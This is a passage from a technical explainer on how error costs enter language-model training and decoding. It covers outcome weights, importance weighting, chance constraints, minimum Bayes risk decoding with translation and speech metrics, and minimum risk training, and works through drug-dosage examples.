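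An outcome weight depends on y, so it does not cancel. Suppose developers give "unsafe" a weight of 5 and "safe" a weight of 1. The formula then multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 5. A true probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 45 to 1, or a probability of 0.978. A true probability of 0.10 becomes 0.357. If the program samples its answers, it will warn readers about more than a third of the drugs that have only a 10% chance of being unsafe.

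The table shows what this does to expected cost when a wrong "safe" costs 5 and a wrong "unsafe" costs 1.

| How the program chooses its output | Drug with a 90% chance of being unsafe | Drug with a 10% chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the unweighted model | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Samples from the weighted model | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Picks the output with the lowest expected cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |

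The weight greatly reduces the cost for the dangerous drug but raises it for the one that is probably safe. Greedy decoding from the weighted model would match the last row, because a weight of 5 makes "unsafe" the more probable token once its true probability passes 1/6, which is the threshold for these costs. So whether an outcome weight gives good decisions depends partly on the decoding method, which developers often choose separately.

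The weight also builds the same threshold into the model for every application. A pharmacist checking an order may want to know about a 2% risk, while someone writing a history of medicine probably wants the most likely answer. If the model reports a calibrated probability of 10%, each application can apply its own costs. With only two possible outputs and a perfectly trained model, an application could still recover the 10% by dividing the weighted odds by 5, and Elkan gives a similar correction for changes in the mix of classes. Undoing thousands of different token weights in an imperfectly trained model would be much harder.

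### What weights cannot express

A weight contains less information than a cost matrix. It is attached to the reference, so it reflects how bad it is to miss that reference but is the same for every wrong output. In the earlier test, a weight of 5 on "unsafe" would raise the expected loss of both the misspelling model and the reversal model from 0.778 to 2.257 nats, so they would still be tied. The log loss remains local with either type of weight.

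This doesn't matter when there are only two outputs, because there is only one way to be wrong, but with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, it discards nearly all of the cost matrix. The weight also distorts choices that don't matter. In the same test, the ideal weighted model would use "dangerous" only about 12% of the time, while the writers used it 40% of the time, and this would not improve safety.

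Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out a different limit in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (supervised fine-tuning). Log loss pushes the reference token's score up and all other scores down. A non-negative weight only multiplies these pushes, so it can strengthen, weaken or remove them, but it can't reverse them. If 5% of writers call a dangerous drug safe, developers who can identify those examples can give them a weight of zero, but they can't use the examples to teach the model that "safe" is wrong, because the score for "safe" goes down only when some other token is the reference. A falsehood that the model makes up itself may never appear as a reference, in which case no weight applies to it directly.

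Li and colleagues limit their result to this direct effect on the scores. A network's predictions share parameters, so training on one example can also lower the probability of a falsehood elsewhere. A negative weight on a token lowers its probability directly, but the loss then has no minimum, and training can keep lowering it by pushing the token's probability ever closer to zero. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, but the logistic function in its loss weakens this effect once the model clearly favours the preferred answer.

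*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* keeps the ordinary training loss and adjusts the model after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues froze the changes that fine-tuning had made to the network, then trained small gates that could shrink, reverse or amplify those changes for each token. On three Qwen models, average scores on mathematics tests were 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than with DFT, a method that weights each token by the model's own probability for it. The gates are trained to make the model's predictions less uncertain, so they contain no information about which errors do harm.

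### When honest probabilities are not good enough

Applying costs at the final decision works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and a threshold of 1/51 (about 2%) requires accuracy at low probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of danger when the true figure is 4%. If missing a danger costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the model outputs "safe" at an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.96 for "unsafe". The same three-point error around 60% would not change the output. Training on the task's costs could focus learning on probabilities near the threshold.

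Operations researchers have studied this trade-off in problems such as the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock before it knows the demand and loses one amount on each unsold item and another on each item it runs short of. With estimate-then-optimize, the shop fits a model of demand by maximum likelihood, the statistical counterpart of likelihood training, and then chooses the order with the lowest expected cost under that model. With integrated estimation and optimization, it chooses the model's parameters so that the resulting orders would have cost the least on past data. Researchers compare the methods by regret, the average extra cost of the chosen order over the best possible one.

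Which method is better depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved that with a well-specified model and enough data, estimating first is better on average and is no more likely than putting the costs into training to exceed any given level of regret. This is because maximum likelihood makes the most efficient use of large samples when the model is right. The ranking reverses when the model is misspecified.

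The reversal makes sense because the shop needs to know only one point on the demand curve. If an unsold item costs 5 and a missing one costs 1, the best order is the quantity that demand falls below one time in six. If the shop's model assumes a symmetrical bell curve but real demand is lopsided, maximum likelihood may put that point in the wrong place because it looks for the best overall fit. Training on the cost moves the curve until the point is about right, even if the rest fits badly.

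Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so dividing models into right and wrong is little help in practice. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compared the model's error with the random error from limited data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. When the model's error is much smaller, estimating first has the lowest regret. When it is much larger, training on the cost does better than estimating first, and choosing the order directly from past data, without a model of demand, does better still.

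When the two errors are of similar size, the methods have no fixed ranking. Estimating first gives the most stable but most biased decisions. In simulated newsvendor problems of this kind, Lan and colleagues found that integrated training had the lowest regret. They also showed that some errors in the model barely affect the decision, so a poor fit alone doesn't justify abandoning maximum likelihood. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) derived consistent finite-sample bounds in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. Large regrets are less likely with integrated training when the model is clearly wrong, and less likely with maximum likelihood when it is nearly right.

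These theorems assume a single best setting of the parameters, which large neural networks don't have, so they are only a rough guide to language models. A small model that has to sacrifice accuracy somewhere resembles the misspecified case, and there is a reasonable argument for using error costs in training to influence where it is accurate. With rare facts, such as a drug's interactions that the model has seen only once, the main problem is too little data, which these results suggest is not by itself a reason to train on error costs.

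### Do weights survive long training?

Weights can also stop working when a network's capacity is very large. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Byrd and Lipton ran each weighting nine times and took a majority vote, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed about a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

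The effect of the weights fades during training because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so getting one right doesn't require getting another wrong. Training can then keep lowering the log loss by scaling up the network's scores. If the correct label leads the wrong one by a score of m, the loss on that example is roughly e^(−m) when m is large. A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the lead by log 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when leads are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this fading effect.

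It is also consistent with the formula for the ideal model. A long passage usually appears only once in a training set, so it has only one continuation there. A model that has memorized the passage gives that continuation a probability of 1, and no positive weight can change this. An outcome weight changes the probabilities only where the model treats passages with different continuations as alike.

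When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still made little difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect because it stops the scores from growing indefinitely, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the L2 setting, which is unrelated to error costs. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, even though removing examples and down-weighting them are interchangeable under Elkan's theorem.

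Their experiment with text is the most relevant to language models. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically stop fine-tuning BERT after three or four passes, when the weights would still have had an effect.

Later studies support the view that weights mainly affect the early part of training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of the network,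 training with and without weights ends at the same solution, and only the order of learning differs.

Weights can have a lasting effect when the model can't fit every example. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied the common shortcut of retraining only a network's last layer, and looked for the weight that gives a rare class and a common class the same error rate. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the textbook weight is 4, the ratio of common to rare examples. But with one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives a weight of 7. With more than two parameters per five examples, no weight can equalize the error rates. The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but the best weight was also larger with less data in their tests on photographs.

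Another possible solution is to change the loss itself. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) analyses a loss that falls polynomially, instead of exponentially, as the lead grows. If the loss is 1/m, where m is the lead, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the lead by 256, and that effect does not become negligible as leads grow. But a model trained this way loses the log loss's guarantee that the true probabilities minimise the expected loss.

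Error weights should keep much of their effect in pre-training, because developers usually train large models with only a few passes over most of the text, and no model can predict with certainty whether a writer will choose "unsafe" or "dangerous". The effect is more likely to fade when developers fine-tune a large model for many passes on a small dataset. In either case, a weight of 5 may not multiply the odds by 5 in the finished model, so developers would have to measure the change.

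### A cap on severe errors

Minimizing expected cost can favor rare severe errors over frequent minor ones. Suppose one way of answering produces only severe errors, each with a cost of 50, in 1% of answers, while another produces only minor errors, each with a cost of 1, in 60% of answers. The first has the lower expected cost, 0.5 against 0.6. But a hospital might not accept a severe error in more than one answer in 200, which would rule out the first. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. To set one, the hospital has to decide how often a severe error is tolerable, rather than how many minor errors equal a severe one.

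Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies this idea to the final decision, without retraining the model. The requirement for each input x is

P(the answer breaks a rule | the program returns an answer) ≤ ε(x)

where ε(x) is the highest acceptable failure rate. The program samples answers to the same question one at a time, checks each one, and keeps track of a confidence bound on the failure rate. If the bound shows that the rate is low enough, the program returns the next answer it samples. If the rate is too high, or still unclear when the sampling budget runs out, the program abstains.

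Mohandas contrasts this with the common practice of rejecting low-confidence answers. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and equally confident in all its answers, a confidence threshold must accept all of them or none, so it can't reduce the failure rate among accepted answers to 5%. Low failure rates matter because failures accumulate. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who asks 100 independent questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

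The framework includes a severity score, which adds up the weights of the rules an answer breaks. But the guarantee counts any violation as a failure, regardless of its weight. To cap severe errors alone, developers would have to count only severe errors as violations and have a way to detect them. The guarantee doesn't cover a reversed instruction that the checker misses.

Low caps are also expensive to certify. After n samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is the observed rate plus

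√( log(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 5%, and even if every sampled answer passes the check, it takes about 1,220 samples to certify a failure rate of at most 5%. A cap of 1% takes about 32,300 samples for a single question.

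## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding use error costs?

The rule of least expected cost is easy to apply when a program has two possible outputs, such as "safe" and "unsafe". But a translation or an answer could be any of countless sentences, too many to list in a cost matrix. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a manageable number of sentences from the model and calculates the costs among those, without changing the model.

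### The procedure

For an input x, the best output is the candidate h with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of h = Σᵧ p(y | x) × cost(h, y)

The sum runs over every sentence y that could be correct, and p(y | x) is the model's probability for that sentence. No program can add up so many terms, so MBR decoding estimates the sum from a sample:

1. Sample a number of outputs from the model, often between 100 and 1,000.
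2. Take one of them as a candidate and compute its cost against each of the samples, as if that sample were the reference.
3. Average these costs.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and return the one with the lowest average.

More likely sentences appear more often in the sample, so an unweighted average already accounts for their probabilities. Most researchers use a utility function instead of a cost function and keep the candidate with the highest average utility. In translation, the utility function is usually an automatic metric designed to compare a translation with a human reference. The sampled sentences replace the human reference and are called pseudo-references.

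Suppose a model translating a prescription gives "take 15 mg" a probability of 0.40, "take 50 mg" 0.35 and "take 50 milligrams" 0.25. The most probable string has a dose of 15 mg, but only because the probability of 50 mg is split between two spellings. If the utility function gives 1 point for the same dose and 0 for a different one, either spelling of 50 mg has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for 15 mg, so minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses 50 mg.

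This utility function treats both mistakes as equally bad. If an overdose is more dangerous, wrongly printing 50 might have a cost of 10 and wrongly printing 15 a cost of 2. Printing 50 then has an expected cost of 0.40 × 10 = 4.0, and printing 15 has an expected cost of 0.60 × 2 = 1.2.

| Output | Probability | Expected utility | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| take 15 mg | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
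| take 50 mg | 0.35 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| take 50 milligrams | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| a request to check the dose | not sampled | not scored | 1.0 |

The choice therefore returns to 15 mg, even though that dose is probably wrong. If a request to check the dose is assigned a cost of 1 for the trouble it causes, it has a lower expected cost than either dose. The model never generated such a request, so the developers would have to add it to the candidates.

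Choosing the most probable output is the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which an exact match costs 0 and everything else costs 1. With that cost function, "take 15 mg" and "take 50 mg" are equally wrong if the reference is "take 50 milligrams". Counting matching words is only slightly better. "Take 50 mg" shares two of its three words with "take 50 milligrams" and two with "take 15 mg", so more than tripling the dose counts the same as writing out the unit.

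### Why the most probable translation is often poor

Goel and Byrne set out MBR decoding for speech recognition in 2000. Recognizers usually chose the most probable sentence, which keeps down the number of sentences with any error, but their developers were judged on the number of wrong words. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied the method to translation. When neural networks replaced earlier translation systems in the following decade, most developers went back to looking for the most probable sentence, using beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step.

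Interest in MBR decoding returned after Eikema and Aziz showed in 2020 that samples from a neural translation model match the statistics of its training data, while beam search outputs do not. A sentence usually has many good translations, so each one gets only a small share of the probability. The most probable output can then be something odd, such as an empty sentence or a repeated phrase.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a German news report about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", which roughly means that people could see it coming. Beam search translated the phrase word for word as "with announcement". A human translator wrote "predictably", and the model gave the human's sentence a probability about four million times lower than the beam search translation.

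The researchers drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and tried several utility functions. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, so it can give a high score to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. Professional translators then marked the errors in the English-to-German results on the MQM scale.

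| Method | Average MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 1.66 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 1.57 |
| Human translation | 0.39 |

The best version reduced the penalty by 23%. With the newer version of BLEURT, major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, major omissions from 18 to 7, and major terminology errors from 151 to 98. In German-to-English translation, the average penalty fell from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference was not statistically significant.

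These gains depended on having a good model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model a quarter of the size and had professionals rate the results from 0 to 6. MBR decoding raised the larger model's rating from 4.47 to 4.67 but lowered the smaller one's from 4.31 to 3.55. A weaker model produces both worse candidates and worse pseudo-references. When the researchers took candidates from one model and pseudo-references from the other, weak candidates reduced quality more than weak pseudo-references did.

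Comparing samples with each other also gives some protection against bad ones. Freitag and colleagues tried two metrics that score each candidate without a reference. The chosen translations got ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, worse than beam search, and some were unrelated to the source sentence. In MBR decoding, such a translation gets a low average score because it differs from nearly all the other samples.

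This protection takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 samples require a million comparisons for every sentence. Freitag and colleagues still saw large gains in BLEURT scores when they compared each candidate with only five pseudo-references. Some developers avoid the delay by training a model on outputs that MBR decoding has chosen.

### Putting weights on words in speech recognition

The translation metrics in these experiments measure general quality, not harm. Speech researchers came closer to an explicit cost function in 2005, when Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding considering Word Significance for Information Retrieval System*, gave each word its own weight. Their weighted word error rate is

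(weights of inserted words + weights of dropped words + weights of substituted words) / (weights of all words spoken)

A substitution has the weight of the correct words or the recognized words, whichever is larger. Suppose number words weigh 10, other words weigh 1, and someone says "take fifteen milligrams daily". If the recognizer gets any one of the four words wrong, the ordinary word error rate is 25%. The weighted rate is 8% for an error in "daily" and 77% if "fifteen" becomes "fifty".

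The researchers used this rate as the cost function for a system that answered spoken questions about Microsoft software. They gave high weights to words that helped find the right support article. The recognizer produced its 100 most probable transcripts of each question, and MBR decoding chose among them. A search counted as successful if the right article was among the first ten results.

| Method | Word error rate | Successful searches |
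|---|---|---|
| Most probable transcript | 19.27% | 60.52% |
| MBR with ordinary word error rate | 18.68% | 60.12% |
| MBR with weighted word error rate | 20.31% | 61.72% |

With the weights, the transcripts had more errors, but people found the right document slightly more often. Reducing the ordinary error rate didn't help them. This is what one would hope for from a sensible cost function, but the improvement came to about six of the 499 questions, which could easily be chance. A perfect transcript would have raised the success rate to only 67.74%, so the effect couldn't have been much larger.

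Weights on words also can't express everything in a cost matrix. If "fifteen" and "fifty" both have a weight of 10, mistaking one for the other gets the same penalty in either direction. In the prescription example, the choice of dose depended on one of these mistakes being five times as bad as the other.

Shafran and Byrne (2004), in *Task-Specific Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding using Learned Edit Distance*, learned their costs from data. They ran a recognizer on 84 hours of spoken Czech testimony and recorded which words it confused. They assigned lower costs to substitutions the recognizer made more often. If it often transcribes "look" as "book", for example, a transcript with "book" is also evidence that the speaker said "look". MBR decoding with these costs reduced the word error rate from 45.4% to 44.4%, compared with 45.0% with standard costs.

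Learned costs of this kind are not based on harm, and may even be low for harmful errors. A recognizer that often confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" would give that confusion a low cost, although it is the kind of error a hospital most wants to avoid. The method was designed to recover the speaker's words, and it improved accuracy slightly.

Modern recognizers benefit from MBR decoding too. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jinnai, 2025) tested it on Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognizers, with BLEU as the utility function. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the largest model's word error rate fell from 4.2% to 3.3% with 64 samples, and to 3.5% with only four. With background noise as loud as the speech, it fell from about 8.1% to 5.7%.

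But on noisy recordings of meetings, the error rate rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of the utterances were a single word, such as "yeah" or "hmm", and the increase was concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words. Jinnai suspects BLEU is the cause, because it relies on matching sequences of up to four words. The same decoding procedure can therefore do better or worse than beam search, depending on whether the utility function suits the material. BLEU doesn't grade severity, so these results don't show whether the remaining errors were more or less serious.

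### Errors that the utility function barely penalizes

A poor choice of utility function can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. MBR decoding picks the candidate with the highest average score from hundreds of candidates. If the utility function barely penalizes a certain kind of error, a candidate with that error can be chosen because of a small advantage in wording.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to find faults in COMET, a neural metric that takes the source sentence as input along with the translation and the reference. They drew 100 samples for each sentence and examined the translations chosen with COMET. One German sentence was about a musician who left his band in 1970. The chosen translation had the right year when the utility function was chrF++, a variant of chrF, but had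 1980 when it was COMET. In several such cases, most of the model's samples had the right number, but the decoding method selected one with a wrong number.

To see how common this was, the researchers checked by hand every number that a script had flagged as wrong. Confirmed errors made up about 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility function, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with one version of COMET, and 16.6% with another version of COMET that was trained on MQM scores. Severity grades in a metric's training data evidently don't guarantee that the metric penalizes the errors that matter most.

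Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much COMET penalizes different errors. They changed one detail in a human translation and compared its average score against the same 100 samples before and after the change. Across several kinds of change, the average score fell by 0.232 for an altered noun, 0.068 for an altered name and 0.037 for an altered number. Changing one digit in a translation from German lowered the score by only 0.024. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so an ordinary difference in phrasing can easily affect the score more than a wrong digit does.

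Poor pseudo-references were only part of the problem. When the researchers used two human translations as references instead, the drop for a changed number was still much smaller than for a changed noun (0.068 against 0.360).

COMET had looked safer in other tests, such as a competition for translation metrics in which it usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But Amrhein and Sennrich point out that real candidates seldom differ in just one respect. A metric may penalize 1980 in place of 1970 when the candidates are otherwise identical, yet still rank the candidate with 1980 higher when the one with 1970 has a clumsy verb. It ranks imperfect candidates properly only if its penalties for different errors are the right size relative to each other. xCOMET's low miss rates for altered numbers came from a similar test, so the same caution applies to them.

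Amrhein and Sennrich tried to correct COMET by training it on more examples of the errors it underrates. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to its original 640,000 training examples, and lowered the scores of the altered translations. With the largest reduction, the retrained metric penalized several kinds of number and name errors more than similar errors in nouns, but it still underrated substituted digits. On a scale where 100 means that all numbers match the source, the score for the German translations it chose rose only from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 95.7 for beam search. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model COMET is built on represents different numbers in very similar ways, which later training may not easily undo. They tested only COMET, and only between English and German, so newer metrics may do better.

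### Combining metrics and cleaning up scores

Different metrics miss different errors, so a flawed translation that scores well on one is less likely to score well on all of them. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this idea with 128 candidate translations per sentence, sampled from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the paper's simplest method, each metric ranks the candidates and the program picks the one with the best average rank. Professional translators then marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

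With a single metric, MBR decoding was generally no better than greedy decoding, and for some combinations of metric and language it was significantly worse. The best mixture of metrics, which combined simple measures of word overlap with neural metrics, was significantly better than greedy decoding overall. The word-overlap measures may have helped with details such as numbers and names, since Amrhein and Sennrich found that BLEU and chrF++ penalize changes to these more than changed nouns.

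Single metrics gave poor results here, even though BLEURT had succeeded earlier. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding used to help mostly by making translations more fluent, and that large language models now write fluently without it. Their results for Chinese user reviews fit this explanation. With MetricX, a neural metric from Google, the penalty for fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22, but the penalty for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. If this is right, MBR decoding with a single general metric now tends to replace harmless errors with misleading ones, although a cost function is meant to reduce the most harmful errors.

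One of those sentences was about a seller who had not yet shipped an order but could do so in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced a slightly awkward but accurate translation. Decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET produced one that said the seller didn't have the item in stock, which a professional gave 10 points for accuracy errors. MetricX compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source, so it can't detect a false statement that many of the samples share.

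Automatic evaluation can hide such failures even when researchers choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Translations chosen with a relative of MetricX scored higher than those from greedy decoding on six other neural metrics, but human raters thought they were worse. Only one rater judged each translation. Developers therefore need people to check whether MBR decoding has reduced serious errors.

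More recently, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the scores themselves in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They found that choosing translations with any metric they tested improved that metric's score more than the others. With COMET as the utility function, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points while BLEU fell by 0.5. But a fall in BLEU is weak evidence that the translations got worse. In the human evaluation by Freitag and colleagues, translations chosen with BLEURT had far fewer errors than those from beam search, despite much lower BLEU scores.

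To remedy this, Soetedjo and colleagues started from the table of scores that MBR decoding computes, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. They used singular value decomposition to break the table into a sum of simple patterns and kept only the strongest one to three, reasoning that these reflect real agreement and the rest is noise. With BLEURT as the utility function and one pattern kept, the BLEURT score fell by about 1 point, but the average standardized score on the other metrics rose by 0.21. The method was less reliable with chrF and didn't help with BLEU.

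This may remove erratic scores, but it can't add information that the table lacks. If a metric hardly distinguishes 15 mg from 50 mg in any comparison, the strongest pattern won't distinguish them either. The evaluation also relied on automatic metrics, so it doesn't show whether readers would find fewer misleading errors.

*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) addresses a different flaw in many metrics, whose scores change if the candidate and the reference swap places. Its method computes scores in both directions and combines them with two other terms, which reflect how well each candidate and each pseudo-reference scores overall. Developers can adjust the weight of all four. The best weights depended mainly on the utility function and much less on whether the task was translation, summarization or describing images. When the researchers applied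 the best weights from one year's English-to-German test to the next year's, the chrF score rose only from 50.05 to 50.18.

Scoring in both directions would also be a mistake for some cost functions. A difference between the directions is a nuisance in a similarity metric, but a cost function may be meant to capture it. In the prescription example, wrongly printing 50 mg costs 10 and wrongly printing 15 mg costs 2. Averaging the two directions would make both mistakes cost 6, and the program would switch to 50 mg because its expected cost would be 2.4, compared with 3.6 for 15 mg.

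### Using an AI judge for general questions

Translation metrics are of little use for grading answers to questions about tax or medicine, so researchers have also used MBR decoding with AI judges to improve how models follow instructions in general. The program samples several answers, and a second language model grades each one, using each of the other answers in turn as the reference. The program then returns the answer with the highest average grade. With 20 samples, this takes 380 gradings.

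A judge is more flexible than a translation metric because developers can describe the cost function in words. They could tell the judge to ignore style and to subtract a lot for a wrong dose or a missing warning. But a judge may not follow these instructions consistently, and Wang's AI judges were less consistent than the human raters. Averaging many gradings evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the judge regularly overlooks wrong doses, because the same mistake will affect all 380 gradings.

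Long answers are also difficult because they have more places to go wrong than a one-sentence translation. A page of medical advice may contain 20 separate claims, and the answer with the best average grade could agree with the other samples on 19 of them but have a dangerous error in the last. A judge that gives one grade for general quality might subtract very little for that error, much as COMET did for an error in a single digit.

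### What the candidates leave out

MBR decoding can only choose from its list of candidates. In Jinnai's test on clean speech, it reached an error rate of 3.3%, while choosing the best of the 64 samples every time would have given 1.3%. A better utility function could close part of that gap, but getting below 1.3% would have required better samples.

Drawing more samples helps some inputs more than others. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 translations of each sentence and measured how quickly the results improved as the number of candidates grew. For one translation model, about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving. The best predictor of whether more samples would help MBR decoding was how much the existing samples differed in meaning. A program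 could therefore save time by drawing extra samples only when the existing ones disagree. The researchers used COMET both to choose the translations and to measure the gain, so some of the gain may have come from exploiting errors in COMET's scoring.

Detecting rare dangers takes more samples than judging ordinary quality. If a model gives a 1% probability to a drug being unsafe, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples will mention the danger. The estimated cost of saying "safe" is then zero, no matter how large a penalty the developers set. A common sampling method makes this worse by never drawing tokens whose probability is below a cutoff, which was between 0.5% and 2% in several of these studies. If missing a danger is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should warn readers once the probability of danger reaches about 0.5%. But with a cutoff of 2%, it would never draw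 a warning whose first token has a probability of 1%.

MBR decoding works best when a model samples the right answer but doesn't rank it first, or when its samples differ on something important. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, every date it samples has a high expected cost, so MBR decoding will choose "I don't know" if developers have added it to the candidates at a moderate cost. But if the model has learned a wrong drug dose from its training text, nearly every sample will repeat it. The wrong dose will then have the lowest expected cost, because MBR decoding estimates cost by comparing each candidate with those samples.

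## How have translation and speech systems been trained on expected cost?

Minimum risk training (MRT) trains the model itself to reduce expected cost, the same quantity that MBR decoding uses to choose an output. MRT compares the model's samples with a reference instead of with each other, and makes high-cost samples less likely. The extra sampling is needed only during training, so developers can then use a fast decoding method.

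### Minimum risk training

Researchers had long used this kind of training for older statistical translation systems. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to neural networks. They started from a model that had already been through likelihood training, and took four steps for each source sentence:

1. Sample up to 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates, and add the reference.
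2. Compute the cost of each candidate by comparing it with the reference.
3. Convert the candidates' probabilities into weights that add up to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted average cost.

The weight of a candidate y for the input x is

Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The sharpness parameter α controls how closely the weights follow the model's probabilities. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal. A candidate that is a million times less probable than another still gets 93% of its weight. Translation quality fell sharply when they raised α to 0.1, and it was also lower at 0.0001.

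The quantity to minimize is

average cost = Σ Q(y) × cost(y)

The cost function can be any rule that gives each candidate a number, because training doesn't need the function's gradient. In principle, that number could be an MQM penalty or a doctor's grade.

To see how training changes the model, suppose the log-probability of one candidate rises slightly. Its weight rises too, and the other weights shrink so that the total stays at one. The average cost goes up if this candidate costs more than average and down if it costs less. Training moves in whichever direction lowers the average, so the push on each candidate's log-probability is

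push on y = α × Q(y) × (average cost − cost(y))

Candidates that are cheaper than average become more likely and costlier ones become less likely. The pushes always add up to zero.

This is a version of the policy gradient, the basic step of reinforcement learning, with a translation as the action and the negative cost as the reward. In the simplest version, the program samples one output at a time, and the factor Q(y) disappears because sampling already produces likely outputs more often. The reinforcement learning stage of preference fine-tuning builds on the same step, but its rewards come from a reward model instead of a hand-written cost function.

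### How the choice of costs changes the update

Suppose a leaflet's reference translation is "Never take these tablets with milk", and the model has three candidates with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely one reverses the instruction, the second has a small grammatical error, and the third is correct. The table shows the push on each candidate under three cost functions, leaving out the constant factor α.

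| Candidate | Weight | Severity costs of 5, 1 and 0 | Word errors (1, 1 and 0) | BLEU costs (0.20, 0.51 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take these tablets with milk | 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Never take these tablet with milk | 0.3 | +0.54 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Never take these tablets with milk | 0.2 | +0.56 | +0.16 | +0.05 |

With severity costs, the average cost is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.8. The slip has a cost of only 1, so training makes it more likely, almost as strongly as it does the correct sentence. This makes sense while the main alternative is a reversed instruction. As the reversal becomes rare, the average falls, and once it is below 1, training starts to make the slip less likely. For example, with weights of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, the average is 0.80 and the push on the slip is −0.11.

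Counting wrong words gives both bad translations a cost of 1. Training then pushes their scores down in proportion to their weights, much as the log loss does. If these three sentences were the only possible outputs, the log loss would push their scores by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, and the pushes in the table are 0.2 times as large. That factor is the weight of the correct sentence, so training with flat costs is slowest where the model is most wrong. If every sample has exactly one wrong word, the scores don't change. Severity costs would still help in that case: if the only samples were the reversal, with weight 0.6, and the slip, with weight 0.4, they would push the reversal's score down by 0.96 and the slip's up by the same amount.

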